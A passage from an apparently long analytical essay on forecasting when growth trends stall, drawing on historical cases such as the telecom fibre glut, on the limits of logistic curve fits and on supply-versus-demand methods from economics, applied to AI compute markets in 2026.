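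Utilities made a similar mistake much later. Many people expected a slowdown in electricity sales to end with the recession in 2009, but Faruqui (2013), in *Surviving Sub-One-Percent Growth*, found that it had persisted. When demand is weak during a recession, forecasters can plausibly treat the weakness as temporary, which makes a lasting change harder to recognise.

### Long-distance fibre

The internet became popular in the mid-1990s, and telecommunications companies raced to lay fibre-optic cable between cities. Many of them relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 12.6 each year. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), two researchers at AT&T, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that traffic was only about doubling each year.

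The claim had some basis. Traffic on the main American internet links rose from about 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, which is close to doubling every 100 days. But traffic then went back to doubling roughly every year, as it had before the surge. The table compares estimates for December of each year with a projection that starts from the 1996 figure.

| Year | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
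|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

After four years, the projection was at least a thousand times too high. Network operators published few statistics, so the estimates are uncertain, but only by a factor of about two.

Several network engineers later discussed the claim's origin. A message from Odlyzko, reproduced by Lee (2010, *off-topic*), connected it to the telephone company WorldCom and its internet subsidiary, UUNet. Yu (2010, *off-topic*) recalled that it had described only UUNet's traffic over a particular period. If so, forecasters mistook one company's growth for the whole market's. The difference matters in AI too, where Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than the world's AI computing capacity.

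Good data could have corrected the mistake, but the US government's internet backbone, whose traffic figures were public, closed in 1995, and private companies kept their numbers secret. CAIDA, an internet research group, noted that reliable growth figures took five years to emerge, and that investors believed the inflated estimates in the meantime.

Even without traffic data, an observer could have checked whether the claim was plausible, and CAIDA wrote that "the math just does not work out". Doubling every 90 days for six years would multiply traffic by about 16 million. Starting from late 1994 levels, that would be enough traffic for 500 million people to each receive 1.5 megabits per second around the clock. But most users still had modems with a top speed of 28 kilobits per second, which they used for about an hour a day.

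According to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet*, the telecommunications crash began in 2000, when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded traffic. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed. Much of the fibre remained dark, meaning no company had connected the equipment needed to send data through it. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, though accounting fraud also contributed.

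Better equipment made the glut worse. Engineers had learned to send many colours of light through one fibre at once, so companies could multiply the capacity of their existing cables and needed fewer new ones, even for the traffic that did arrive.

Internet traffic was still doubling every year when demand for new fibre collapsed, so demand for traffic had not saturated. Companies had bought fibre for customers they expected to have later, which made demand for it depend on forecasts. If traffic doubles every year, a network with eight times the capacity it needs takes three years to fill. Its owner may buy no new cable in that time, even though traffic grows eightfold. Coffman and Odlyzko expected supply and demand to come roughly into balance within a few years if traffic kept growing at the same rate.

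### Signs of each stall

The table lists the signs that were visible shortly before or after each trend stopped.

| Trend | Prices | Orders | Idle capacity | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Extra speed took more and more power | Intel cancelled Tejas and the 4 GHz Pentium 4 | Little sign of any | More cores per chip |
| Airliner speed | Supersonic tickets were far more expensive | Airlines gave up most Concorde options | Expensive seats were hard to fill | Larger, cheaper jets |
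| Electricity use | Rose after decades of decline | Utilities cancelled over 100 reactors | Power stations exceeded demand | Insulation and efficient equipment |
| Long-distance fibre | Collapsed | Companies stopped most new construction | Much of the fibre remained dark | More data through each fibre |

Cancelled orders appear in all four rows, so they are little help in identifying the cause. The reasons for the cancellations are more useful. Intel dropped a product that it could no longer improve without excessive power use, but quickly offered buyers another way to get more performance. Fibre companies already had too much of a product that still worked well, so they stopped building it.

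Idle capacity shows only that demand was weaker than suppliers had expected. American electricity use kept growing after 1973 and internet traffic kept doubling after 2000, yet both industries had far too much capacity. Prices help distinguish the two cases. Electricity became more expensive because it cost more to supply, while fibre capacity became cheaper because sellers had too much of it. Prices are a less reliable guide when regulators set them or when suppliers are also improving the product.

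Four cases can't show how often these signs lead to a stall. They are well known because the trends stopped and someone later worked out why. A fair test would also include trends that showed the same signs but continued. For example, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing exponentially after clock speeds levelled off. TSMC's packaging shortage in 2024 was also short-lived.

These cases show that experts inside an industry don't always recognise a limit in time, even when they have measured it themselves. A technology can also keep improving after one trend ends, as it did with multicore chips and cheaper air travel. But a forecaster who expects every limit to be final can be just as wrong. Someone who concluded from the overheating chips of the mid-1980s that clock speeds would soon stop rising would have missed a further increase of more than 200-fold.

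## Why a fitted growth curve cannot name the cause

Forecasters who expect a trend to level off often fit a logistic curve to it. This S-shaped curve starts out exponential and flattens at a fixed maximum. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst introduced it in 1838 to describe population growth. If y is the quantity at time t, it grows at the rate

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y / L)

where r is the early growth rate and L is the maximum. The term in brackets is the share of the maximum still unfilled. While y is small, this term is close to one and growth is almost exponential. As y approaches L, the term falls to zero and growth stops. The solution is

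y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date when the quantity reaches half its maximum. This halfway point is also the turning point, after which the quantity adds less each year.

### Early growth and the maximum

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first grows about fivefold a year, as frontier training compute does. The table shows its path for three different maxima and for pure exponential growth.

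| Years from start | Maximum 100 | Maximum 1,000 | Maximum 10,000 | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 56 | 111 | 123 | 125 |
| 4 | 86 | 385 | 588 | 625 |
| 5 | 97 | 758 | 2,381 | 3,125 |

After two years, the curves with maxima of 1,000 and 10,000 differ by about 2%. Outside estimates of a training run's compute are much less precise than that, so a forecaster could not tell the two curves apart.

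A trend can also show rapid growth shortly before it slows. At a tenth of its maximum, the quantity is still growing at a rate of 5^0.9, or about 4.3 times a year. It reaches half its maximum ln(9) / ln(5), or about 1.4 years, later, and grows by just two thirds in the year after that.

Fast growth makes the date of a slowdown easier to estimate. If two curves have the same early path but one has a maximum ten times higher, that curve reaches half its maximum ln(10) / r years later, where r is the exponential growth rate. The delay is about 1.4 years at fivefold annual growth and about 6.6 years for a quantity that doubles every two years. Epoch AI's estimates of the latency limit on a single training run span a factor of 33, but at fivefold annual growth this changes the halfway date by only about two years. This holds only if growth stays near fivefold until the limit is close. The final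 size of the run remains just as uncertain.

### Estimating the maximum from data

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, tested how well a logistic fit can recover the maximum of an S-curve. They generated data from known S-curves, added random errors and ran about 35,000 fits, varying the size of the errors and how much of the curve the data covered. When the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the estimated maximum was less than 20% off with 90% confidence. Modis's 1992 book gives the same confidence level, according to the reading notes *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), but Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, puts it at 95%.

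Real forecasts are likely to have larger errors than the simulated ones. The simulated data came from true logistic curves, so the error figures don't account for the risk that growth follows some other shape. Real data can also be much less accurate. When Modis updated a curve of American AIDS cases after ten years, some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%. And a forecaster can't know that the data cover half the curve without knowing the maximum.

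Modis also warns that fitted curves tend to flatten too early and too low. To compensate, Modis runs several fits and keeps the one with the highest maximum. A forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates made this way was still 18% too low ten years later, though Modis notes this was within the expected error.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early observations contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about whatever will eventually slow it. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide range of plausible maxima when the data covered only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that some researchers trust no estimate of the maximum made before the halfway point.

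Growth can stay exactly exponential until it reaches half its maximum and only then begin to slow. Sandberg and colleagues show that the maximum cannot be inferred from data before that point, even if the data are perfect. A supply bottleneck could produce this pattern, since a developer has no reason to build more slowly while the grid has plenty of spare capacity.

Sandberg and colleagues found that, in practice, fits tend to put the turning point close to the present and the maximum at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak many times since, while production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total, and by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues chose these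 examples because the forecasts failed, so the examples don't show how often such forecasts go wrong. But the errors are in the direction the theory predicts, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the maximum as a lower bound.

A recent forecast of AI capabilities seems to have the same problem. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had found that this horizon was growing exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models and put the turning point in June 2025, less than six months before the newest model in its data was released.

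Ge and colleagues' curve fitted past horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison was uneven because it measured errors in the horizon itself. They had minimised those errors, while METR had minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and present a plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

Later results don't show the slowdown. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data up to May 2026 and did not dispute the exponential growth. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models were weaker at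 tasks that require judgment.

The unit of measurement can also change the shape of a curve. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady progress could therefore look like a slowdown on METR's chart.

### Forecasts without a maximum

Many forecasters extend a trend without estimating any maximum. Wright's law, which T. P. Wright proposed in a 1936 study of aircraft costs, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The general form of Moore's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the two laws roughly tied as the most accurate methods in an earlier test by Nagy and colleagues.

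The two laws give the same forecast while production grows exponentially, because cumulative production then doubles at regular intervals, but their forecasts differ once that growth stalls. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and yearly production has long been doubling every year. Cost then falls 20% a year. If yearly production stops growing, the next doubling of the cumulative total takes two years and the one after that takes four. Wright's law therefore predicts that cost will fall more slowly after a stall, but forecasters need another way to predict the stall.

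Farmer and Lafond used a version of Moore's law to work out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, and each shock has a lasting effect on cost. They then pretended to be at various dates in the past and used six years of data at a time to forecast the costs of 53 technologies up to 20 years ahead. In their basic model, the expected squared error is proportional to

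τ + τ² / m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With five past changes, a typical error ten years ahead is five times as large as one a year ahead.

The actual squared errors were about twice what this basic model predicted, partly because cost changes in neighbouring years tend to be similar. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well. They could then estimate a 5% chance that the price of solar panels, whose cost had been falling about 10% a year, would be at least as high in 2030 as in 2013. Few logistic forecasts have error bars tested this thoroughly.

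But the model has no mechanism for stopping a trend, because its drift stays constant and past breaks in trend only widen the error bars. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. Someone forecasting at the start could not have known which ones to exclude, so the error bars may be too narrow for a new technology. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

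The method is also better suited to costs than to quantities. Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Solar energy had grown roughly exponentially, at 42.5% a year, and they calculated that it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027 if past trends continued. But if the same trend continued for about five more years, solar would supply more energy than the world uses. For AI, the method could give useful error bars for chip performance per dollar, but extrapolating spending or training compute raises the same problem as extrapolating solar production, because both are quantities.

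### What the maximum leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of the maximum would not explain why growth stops there. If AI compute in use levels off at 100 units, the reason could be that customers don't want more even at a lower price, or that the grid can power only 100. In the logistic equation, the unfilled share (1 − y / L) could stand for customers who have not yet bought or for unused electricity. Either way, the same data would produce the same r, L and quality of fit.

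Demand saturation and technical ceilings lead to different forecasts. For example, a valuable new use for AI would restart growth if demand had been saturated, but would only raise prices if a shortage of electricity were limiting growth. Price data could distinguish these cases, but a logistic curve fitted to quantities leaves prices out.

The shape of a slowdown does not reliably identify its cause. Demand might fade gradually because buyers have different needs, but orders for long-distance fibre collapsed suddenly for lack of customers. On the supply side, a power shortage might stop growth suddenly, while longer lead times could slow the supply of compute gradually. The shape also becomes visible only after growth has begun to slow, when a forecast is less useful.

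Modis argues that a good fit over a large part of the curve is evidence of logistic growth, and so of competition for a limited resource. Even if that is right, the resource could be customers' money or megawatts. The curve is much more useful when the forecaster already knows the limit, as with an epidemic, which can't infect more people than there are in the population. For a quantity growing as fast as training compute, even a rough independent estimate of the limit would give a useful date for when growth will level off. The forecaster would have to get that estimate by studying buyers and suppliers, because the curve can't provide it.

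### Successive S-curves

A common objection is that no single maximum matters, because a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. Chip designers added cores when clock speeds stopped rising, and computers kept improving. Modis describes long-term growth as a cascade of S-curves, and calculates that the succession is smoothest if the new process is 3% complete when the old one reaches about 90%. COVID-19 cases in the United States also followed two logistic steps between March and July 2020, so the maximum of the first step was a poor guide to the eventual total.

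Ge and colleagues proved that when several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points are multiplied together, growth continues until the last turning point but slows each time a component levels off. For example, three components that each grow 1.71-fold a year together produce fivefold annual growth. This falls to about 2.9-fold when the first levels off and 1.7-fold when the second does, and growth stops after the third.

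Ge and colleagues applied this idea to AI with two components, the base model and its training in reasoning, and estimated turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. METR's November 2026 results don't show a plateau, but they came only five months after the second date. Ge and colleagues accept that another breakthrough as important as reasoning would extend the growth. Their theorem can't predict such a breakthrough because it takes the number of components as given.

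The objection is therefore right about long-run forecasts based on a single fitted maximum. But a successor has to overcome whatever stopped the previous technology. Better chips can get around a technical ceiling on computing, but they won't restart growth if customers don't want more output. Some limits apply to every successor. For example, no training run can use more than all of the world's AI chips. A successor may also arrive late. If training compute stopped growing for two years and then resumed its fivefold annual growth, it would remain at 1/25 of the old trend.

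## Methods that tell weak demand from short supply

A supply shortage and weak demand can slow sales equally, but they push the price in opposite directions. Buyers outbid each other during a shortage, which raises the price above its earlier trend, while sellers facing weak demand undercut each other and bring it below that trend.

The price of compute has to be compared with its trend, because an operation on an AI chip normally gets about a third cheaper each year. Suppose growth in compute sales slows from 2.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year. If the price fell by 10% that year, it would be about 34% above the trend, which points to short supply. If it fell by 60%, it would be about 40% below the trend, which points to weak demand.

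| | Sales below trend | Sales above trend |
|---|---|---|
| Price above trend | Supply fell short | Demand grew faster than usual |
| Price below trend | Demand weakened | Supply grew faster than usual |

*Decomposing Supply and Demand Driven Inflation* (Shapiro, 2024) applied this logic to 129 categories of American consumer spending. Shapiro predicted each month's price and quantity from the previous twelve months of both, then attributed the change to demand if the actual figures were both above or both below the predictions, and to supply if one was above and the other below. The results fit known events, since the demand-driven part of inflation fell during recessions. *Supply Side Expansion Has Driven the Decline in Inflation* (Konczal, 2023) used a similar test and found falling prices with rising quantities, a sign of expanding supply, in 73% of 123 categories.

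The test is less clear when sellers can expand output at a constant unit cost. Weak demand then reduces sales but leaves the price on its trend, because the price follows costs. The saturated cloth market that Bessen described could be an example. Lower-than-expected sales at an on-trend price therefore also suggest weak demand, provided that sellers were free to raise the price.

### Adjusting the price for quality

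*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked the prices that software developers pay for language models. During 2025 the average price stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Yet the price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years. The average did not show this decline because customers had kept moving to better models. A forecaster who expected falling prices and looked only at the average might have inferred a shortage.

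Benchmark scores can correct only roughly for differences in quality. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet supplied only about a quarter of the tokens in the study's data in December 2025. Either the benchmarks don't measure something that customers pay for, or customers undervalue open models.

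A shortage of computing capacity should show up sooner in the prices of open models, which many competing companies host, because those prices change more often. Weighted by use, open models changed price in 10.5% of weeks, compared with only 0.9% for closed models. Another way to hold quality constant is to track the rental price of a particular chip. That price should normally fall as better chips arrive, so a sustained rise would be strong evidence that capacity is short or demand has jumped.

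The baseline trend can be misleading if it covers too short a period. Someone who measured chip performance per dollar only before or only after the switch to Blackwell chips would have misjudged its normal rate of change, so the baseline should span at least one switch between chip generations.

### The identification problem

In 1914 the economist Henry Moore found that the price of pig iron tended to rise when its quantity rose, and presented this as a new kind of demand law. Philip Wright pointed out the mistake a year later. Business conditions shift the demand for iron, so Moore had probably traced something closer to a supply curve. The editorial *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) recounts Wright's warning that if ironmakers quadrupled their output in the hope of higher prices, Moore's prediction would fail them.

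Economists call this the identification problem. Let p be the price and q the quantity, both as percentage deviations from trend. For small changes,

demand: q = −ε · p + u

supply: q = σ · p + v

where ε is the size of the price elasticity of demand, σ is the elasticity of supply, and u and v are shifts in demand and supply. The market settles where both equations hold, so

p = (u − v) / (σ + ε)

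Each observed price reflects shifts in both supply and demand, so price and quantity data alone cannot separate them. But if an outside event changes supply (v) and not demand (u), the change in quantity divided by the change in price equals −ε. In a 1928 study of flaxseed, Wright used the yield per acre, which depends mostly on the weather. *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* (Angrist and Krueger, 2001) reports that Wright averaged six such estimates and got a demand elasticity of 0.80 in size. To estimate the supply elasticity, Wright needed events that shifted only demand, such as changes in the price of cottonseed, a substitute. That estimate was 2.4.

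These elasticities can be used to divide a slowdown between supply and demand. Suppose compute sales are 12% below trend and the price is 8% above it, with ε = 0.5 and σ = 1. Then the demand shift is u = −12 + 4 = −8 and the supply shift is v = −12 − 8 = −20. The fall in supply alone would have cut sales by 6.7%, and the fall in demand alone would have cut them by 5.3%. The price test correctly indicates a supply problem but does not show that weak demand caused almost half of the shortfall. Shapiro also warns that the signs show that one side shifted but not how much the other contributed.

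*State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, makes the same kind of mistake as Moore. It compared the prices and use of different models, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concluded that demand responds weakly to price. But expensive models tend to be better, which increases demand for them, so the comparison can't show how much a model's use would grow if its price fell by 10%.

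Demirer and colleagues came closer by using daily price differences between companies that host the same model. They estimated elasticities just above one in size, though they could not fully rule out that hosts had changed prices in response to demand. Customers can switch between hosts much more easily than they can give up AI, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts are unlikely to produce a Jevons effect in the short run. The long-run elasticity could be higher because new uses take longer to develop.

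### Events that shift only one side

An event can help tell weak demand from short supply if it strongly affects one of the two sides of the market and would have happened regardless of the other. Few events in AI meet both conditions as well as weather does in the flaxseed market, where it changes the size of the harvest.

American export controls on advanced chips reduce the supply available to Chinese developers and leave more chips for buyers elsewhere, because chipmakers lose some of their customers. Because the controls change supply, they can help to measure demand in China. But buyers who expect a restriction stock up, which raises demand before it takes effect and lowers it afterwards, so the analyst has to leave out the months of stockpiling. Chinese and worldwide sales also have to be analysed separately, because the controls reduce supply in China and increase it elsewhere.

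The present memory shortage raises the cost of AI chips, but it isn't a pure supply event because AI developers' own demand helped to cause it. If demand for AI chips jumps, the price of memory rises, and an analyst who treats that rise as an outside event will mistake a change in demand for a change in supply. A fire or an earthquake at a memory plant would be a much better event to study, as long as it didn't also damage the customers' data centres.

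The sudden release of a cheap rival model adds supply to the market for AI output but reduces demand for an established developer's models, much as cheap cottonseed reduced demand for flaxseed. It raises demand for compute if there is a Jevons effect and may lower it if there isn't. The release may also convince investors that AI is more promising, or that large training runs are less necessary. An analyst can therefore learn little about compute from the release without other evidence of which effect was largest.

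Price cuts by developers can also be hard to attribute to supply or demand. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and its Terra model by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to more efficient serving, which would make them the result of a change in supply. But Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes customers who had become more interested in price and growing pressure from cheaper Chinese models. If OpenAI was responding to that pressure, the cuts partly reflected weaker demand for its models.

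Usage did rise sharply during a separate promotion on OpenRouter. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of the discounted models rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, while use of the undiscounted Sol rose only 1.1-fold. Most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other developers. The promotion therefore shows that customers readily switch between models, but it is much weaker evidence of how much total demand grows when AI gets cheaper.

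*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) treats OpenAI's price cuts and cheaper releases in 2023 and 2024 as supply shocks. That assumption is safer here than in a study of demand for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI presumably didn't set its prices with online reviews in mind.

### When the price does not balance the market

The methods above assume that the price adjusts until demand equals supply. If a developer keeps its list price fixed while its servers are full, demand exceeds what it can serve, and its sales don't show by how much.

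Fair and Jaffee (1972), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, worked on this problem using the American housing market. The number of houses that builders started each month could depend on how many people wanted mortgages or on how much money lenders had. The price was the mortgage rate. Karapanagiotis (2024), in *The R Package markets*, sets out the model in modern form. The quantity traded, Q, is the smaller of demand D and supply S:

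Q = min(D, S)

The price changes in proportion to the gap:

ΔP = (D − S) / γ

The constant γ measures how slowly the price adjusts. If the price rises, demand exceeds supply, so Q equals supply and unobserved demand is Q + γ · ΔP. If the price falls, Q equals demand and unobserved supply is Q − γ · ΔP.

Fair and Jaffee tried four ways of estimating demand and supply. One used no price information, two used only the direction of the price change, and one used its size. Sorting months by direction and then fitting demand and supply separately creates a bias, because the months used to estimate demand are disproportionately those in which demand happened to be low. *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium: A Further Study* (Fair and Kelejian, 1974) modified one of the directional methods so that its estimates approach the true values as the sample grows.

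Maddala and Nelson (1974), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium*, estimated four versions of the model by choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In the simplest version, the analyst doesn't know which side limited sales in any month. The probability of observing a quantity q (strictly, its probability density) therefore adds up both possibilities:

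P(D = q and S > q) + P(S = q and D > q)

Each month then provides some evidence about both curves. The most flexible version also lets the price depend on factors other than the gap between demand and supply. An analyst of AI would need to include the normal fall in the cost of computing among these factors, because otherwise the model would classify nearly every quarter as a glut.

These estimates can be fragile. When Karapanagiotis refitted the models to housing data from the late 1950s and the 1960s, the price rule classified 111 months as excess demand and 18 as excess supply, but it counts any month with an unchanged mortgage rate as excess demand. The estimated immediate effect of the mortgage rate on demand also ranged from −0.8 to −10.6 across versions, partly because their equations differed slightly. AI markets have a much shorter history than the housing data covers and change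 faster, so precise estimates for them deserve even less trust.

### An example over six quarters

Suppose the price of renting compute normally falls 10% a quarter, or about a third a year. An analyst believes that each percentage point above or below this trend corresponds to a gap of 2 units between demand and supply, so γ = 2. The first three columns of figures are data, and the rest are calculated from the model.

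| Quarter | Units sold | Price change | Points above trend | Demand | Supply | Limiting side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −10% | 0 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 2 | 120 | −4% | +6 | 132 | 120 | Supply |
| 3 | 130 | +2% | +12 | 154 | 130 | Supply |
| 4 | 150 | −7% | +3 | 156 | 150 | Supply |
| 5 | 158 | −15% | −5 | 158 | 168 | Demand |
| 6 | 160 | −20% | −10 | 160 | 180 | Demand |

Sales growth slows to 8% in the third quarter because supply is short, and to 5% in the fifth because demand is weak. Someone who ignored the price trend would also infer weak demand in the second and fourth quarters, because the price fell in both.

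Demand almost stops growing in the fourth quarter, but sales still rise 15% because suppliers are catching up with customers they couldn't serve before. A forecaster who watched only sales would not see the saturation until the fifth quarter.

The limiting side in each quarter doesn't depend on γ, but the timing of the saturation does. Fourth-quarter demand would still have grown 8% if γ were 1, but would have fallen 9% if γ were 4. The trend matters even more in a close case. If the normal decline were 5% a quarter instead of 10%, the limiting side in the fourth quarter would switch from supply to demand.

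### Backlogs, idle chips and cancelled orders

Sellers often cut prices so slowly that the size of the drop doesn't reveal a glut. Case (2008), in *The Central Role of Home Prices in the Current Financial Crisis*, describes American house prices as "sticky downward", with excess houses absorbed only as new households form. Lazear, in *Why Do Inventories Rise When Demand Falls in Housing and Other Markets*, argues that this can be rational: sellers don't know what each buyer will pay, so they lower prices too little to keep sales from falling, and unsold stock builds up.

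Some prices can't move for a time, so the analyst has to rely on other signs to tell weak demand from short supply. Maddala, in *Methods of Estimation for Models of Markets with Bounded Price Variation*, distinguishes controlled markets where trade continues at the smaller of the quantities demanded and supplied from those where an imbalance stops trade. An AI subscription with a fixed monthly fee and usage limits resembles the first kind, because customers still get service, but less than they want.

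| Sign | Usual interpretation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Growing backlog | Supply is short | Buyers may place the same order with several suppliers |
| Longer delivery times | Supply is short | Newer products or larger projects may simply take longer |
| Idle capacity | Demand is weak | Chips may be waiting for power, memory or a building |
| Full capacity | Supply is short | The owner may fill spare hours with work of little value |
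| Usage limits | Demand exceeds supply | A flat fee may make heavy users unprofitable even when chips are free |
| Cancelled orders | Demand is weak | Buyers may be dropping duplicates or waiting for a better chip |

Double ordering can make a stable market look like a boom followed by a crash. Suppose three developers each need 100,000 chips and the only supplier can make 240,000. The supplier fills 80% of every order, so each developer gets 80,000. Next time, each orders 125,000, hoping to get 100,000. Total orders rise to 375,000, the supplier can fill only 64% of them, and each developer still gets 80,000. If they make the same correction again, orders reach about 469,000, although nobody needs more chips. Once the supplier can make 300,000, the developers cut their orders to what they need, and total orders fall by 36%.

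Orders are better evidence of demand when buyers commit money to them. A developer that pays in advance or signs a contract it can't cancel has less reason to exaggerate its needs. The reported offers by SK Hynix's customers to pay for new production lines are therefore more convincing than a long order book. But even firm orders only show what buyers expect to need. Fibre companies also spent money on cables for traffic that took years to arrive.

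Capacity figures are most useful when they cover the whole supply chain. Chips may sit idle because a data centre has no grid connection, even when customers want all the compute those chips could provide. Demand for chips would then look weak even though usable compute was in short supply. An analyst who found idle chips, rising rental prices and long queues for power would have good reason to think that the grid was limiting supply.

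### GATE, a model of the whole economy

Economists can also simulate how demand and supply affect each other over decades. Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, to study the effects of AI automation. It has three connected modules:

- The AI development module converts spending on chips, factories and research into effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of hardware and algorithms.
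- The automation module converts effective compute into work. Compute for training and inference together determines which share of tasks AI can do and how much AI labour is available for each.
- The macroeconomic module combines that work with human labour and capital to calculate output, part of which goes back into AI.

In the model, an imaginary planner chooses investment to maximise the present value of people's future consumption. Users can set a limit on hardware efficiency, and the model includes constraints from energy and from the heat that very large amounts of computing would release. Adjustment costs make it more expensive to expand computing or other capital rapidly than gradually.

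An analyst can use GATE to run experiments that are impossible in a real market, such as running the model with a low limit on hardware efficiency and again with a much higher one. If compute followed nearly the same path in both runs for ten years, the limit was not holding back growth in the model during those years. Running the model again with lower adjustment costs would show how much the expense of rapid construction mattered. An analyst can't use price tests to answer such questions about a limit that nobody has reached yet.

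The answers still depend on the assumptions. One of GATE's main results is that the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's yearly output. Epoch AI calls this prediction dubious in the newsletter essay on lead times described earlier. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

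Several assumptions raise the investment estimate. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much AI will raise output, while real investors could lose most of their money if they overestimate it. The planner also counts benefits to the whole of society, whereas a developer earns only the part that customers pay for. Users can switch on an add-on for uncertainty and another in which investors ignore some of the wider benefits of research, both of which should reduce investment.

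Adjustment costs also don't fully represent construction delays. They let the planner always build faster by paying more, even if a new chip factory would take four years whatever the budget. Epoch AI notes that GATE doesn't explicitly model delays in which one step has to wait for another. The model can therefore understate the supply bottlenecks that forecasters would most like to detect.

GATE is weaker still on saturation. Its creators call its treatment of demand relatively simple, without differences in people's preferences or detailed substitution between products. It can't show customers getting enough of one kind of AI work and moving on to another. It also leaves out the availability of training data. The model is more useful for testing how assumed limits interact than for finding out whether buyers or suppliers are holding back growth now.

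### A checklist for forecasters

1. Choose one market and one unit. Chips, rented compute and tokens can face different limits at the same time, and one company's sales may not represent the market.
2. Adjust the price for quality by following the same chip or the cheapest model that reaches a fixed standard. Estimate the normal trend over several years.
3. Compare both price and sales with their trends. Repeat the comparison with a slightly faster and a slightly slower price trend, and treat the result as unclear if the answer changes.
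4. Find out whether sellers really change their prices. If they don't, look at queues, usage limits and idle capacity instead.
5. Give more weight to prepayments and binding contracts than to orders that buyers can cancel for free.
6. Trace idle equipment back through the supply chain to see whether it lacks customers or a missing part.
7. Look for an outside event that moved only one side, and check whether it would have happened if the other side had been different.
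8. Before the next figures arrive, write down the price and sales that each explanation predicts.

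## Whether demand or supply limits AI compute in 2026

Supply limited AI compute for most of 2026. Chips that were several years old became more expensive to rent when they would normally have become cheaper, and AI companies rationed access to their models. Direct estimates of token supply and demand are much less conclusive, because capacity may have far exceeded use in the spring. Growth in spending on AI models slowed in November, which could be an early sign of weaker demand.

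### How many tokens the chips could produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

Serving a request has two stages. A rack of 72 chips first processes the whole prompt at once, which mostly takes arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time and has to load the model's parameters from memory for every token, so this stage mostly takes data movement. A rack can do arithmetic for some users while it moves data for others, so the slower activity sets the pace. If B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, a GB200 rack needs about

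max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

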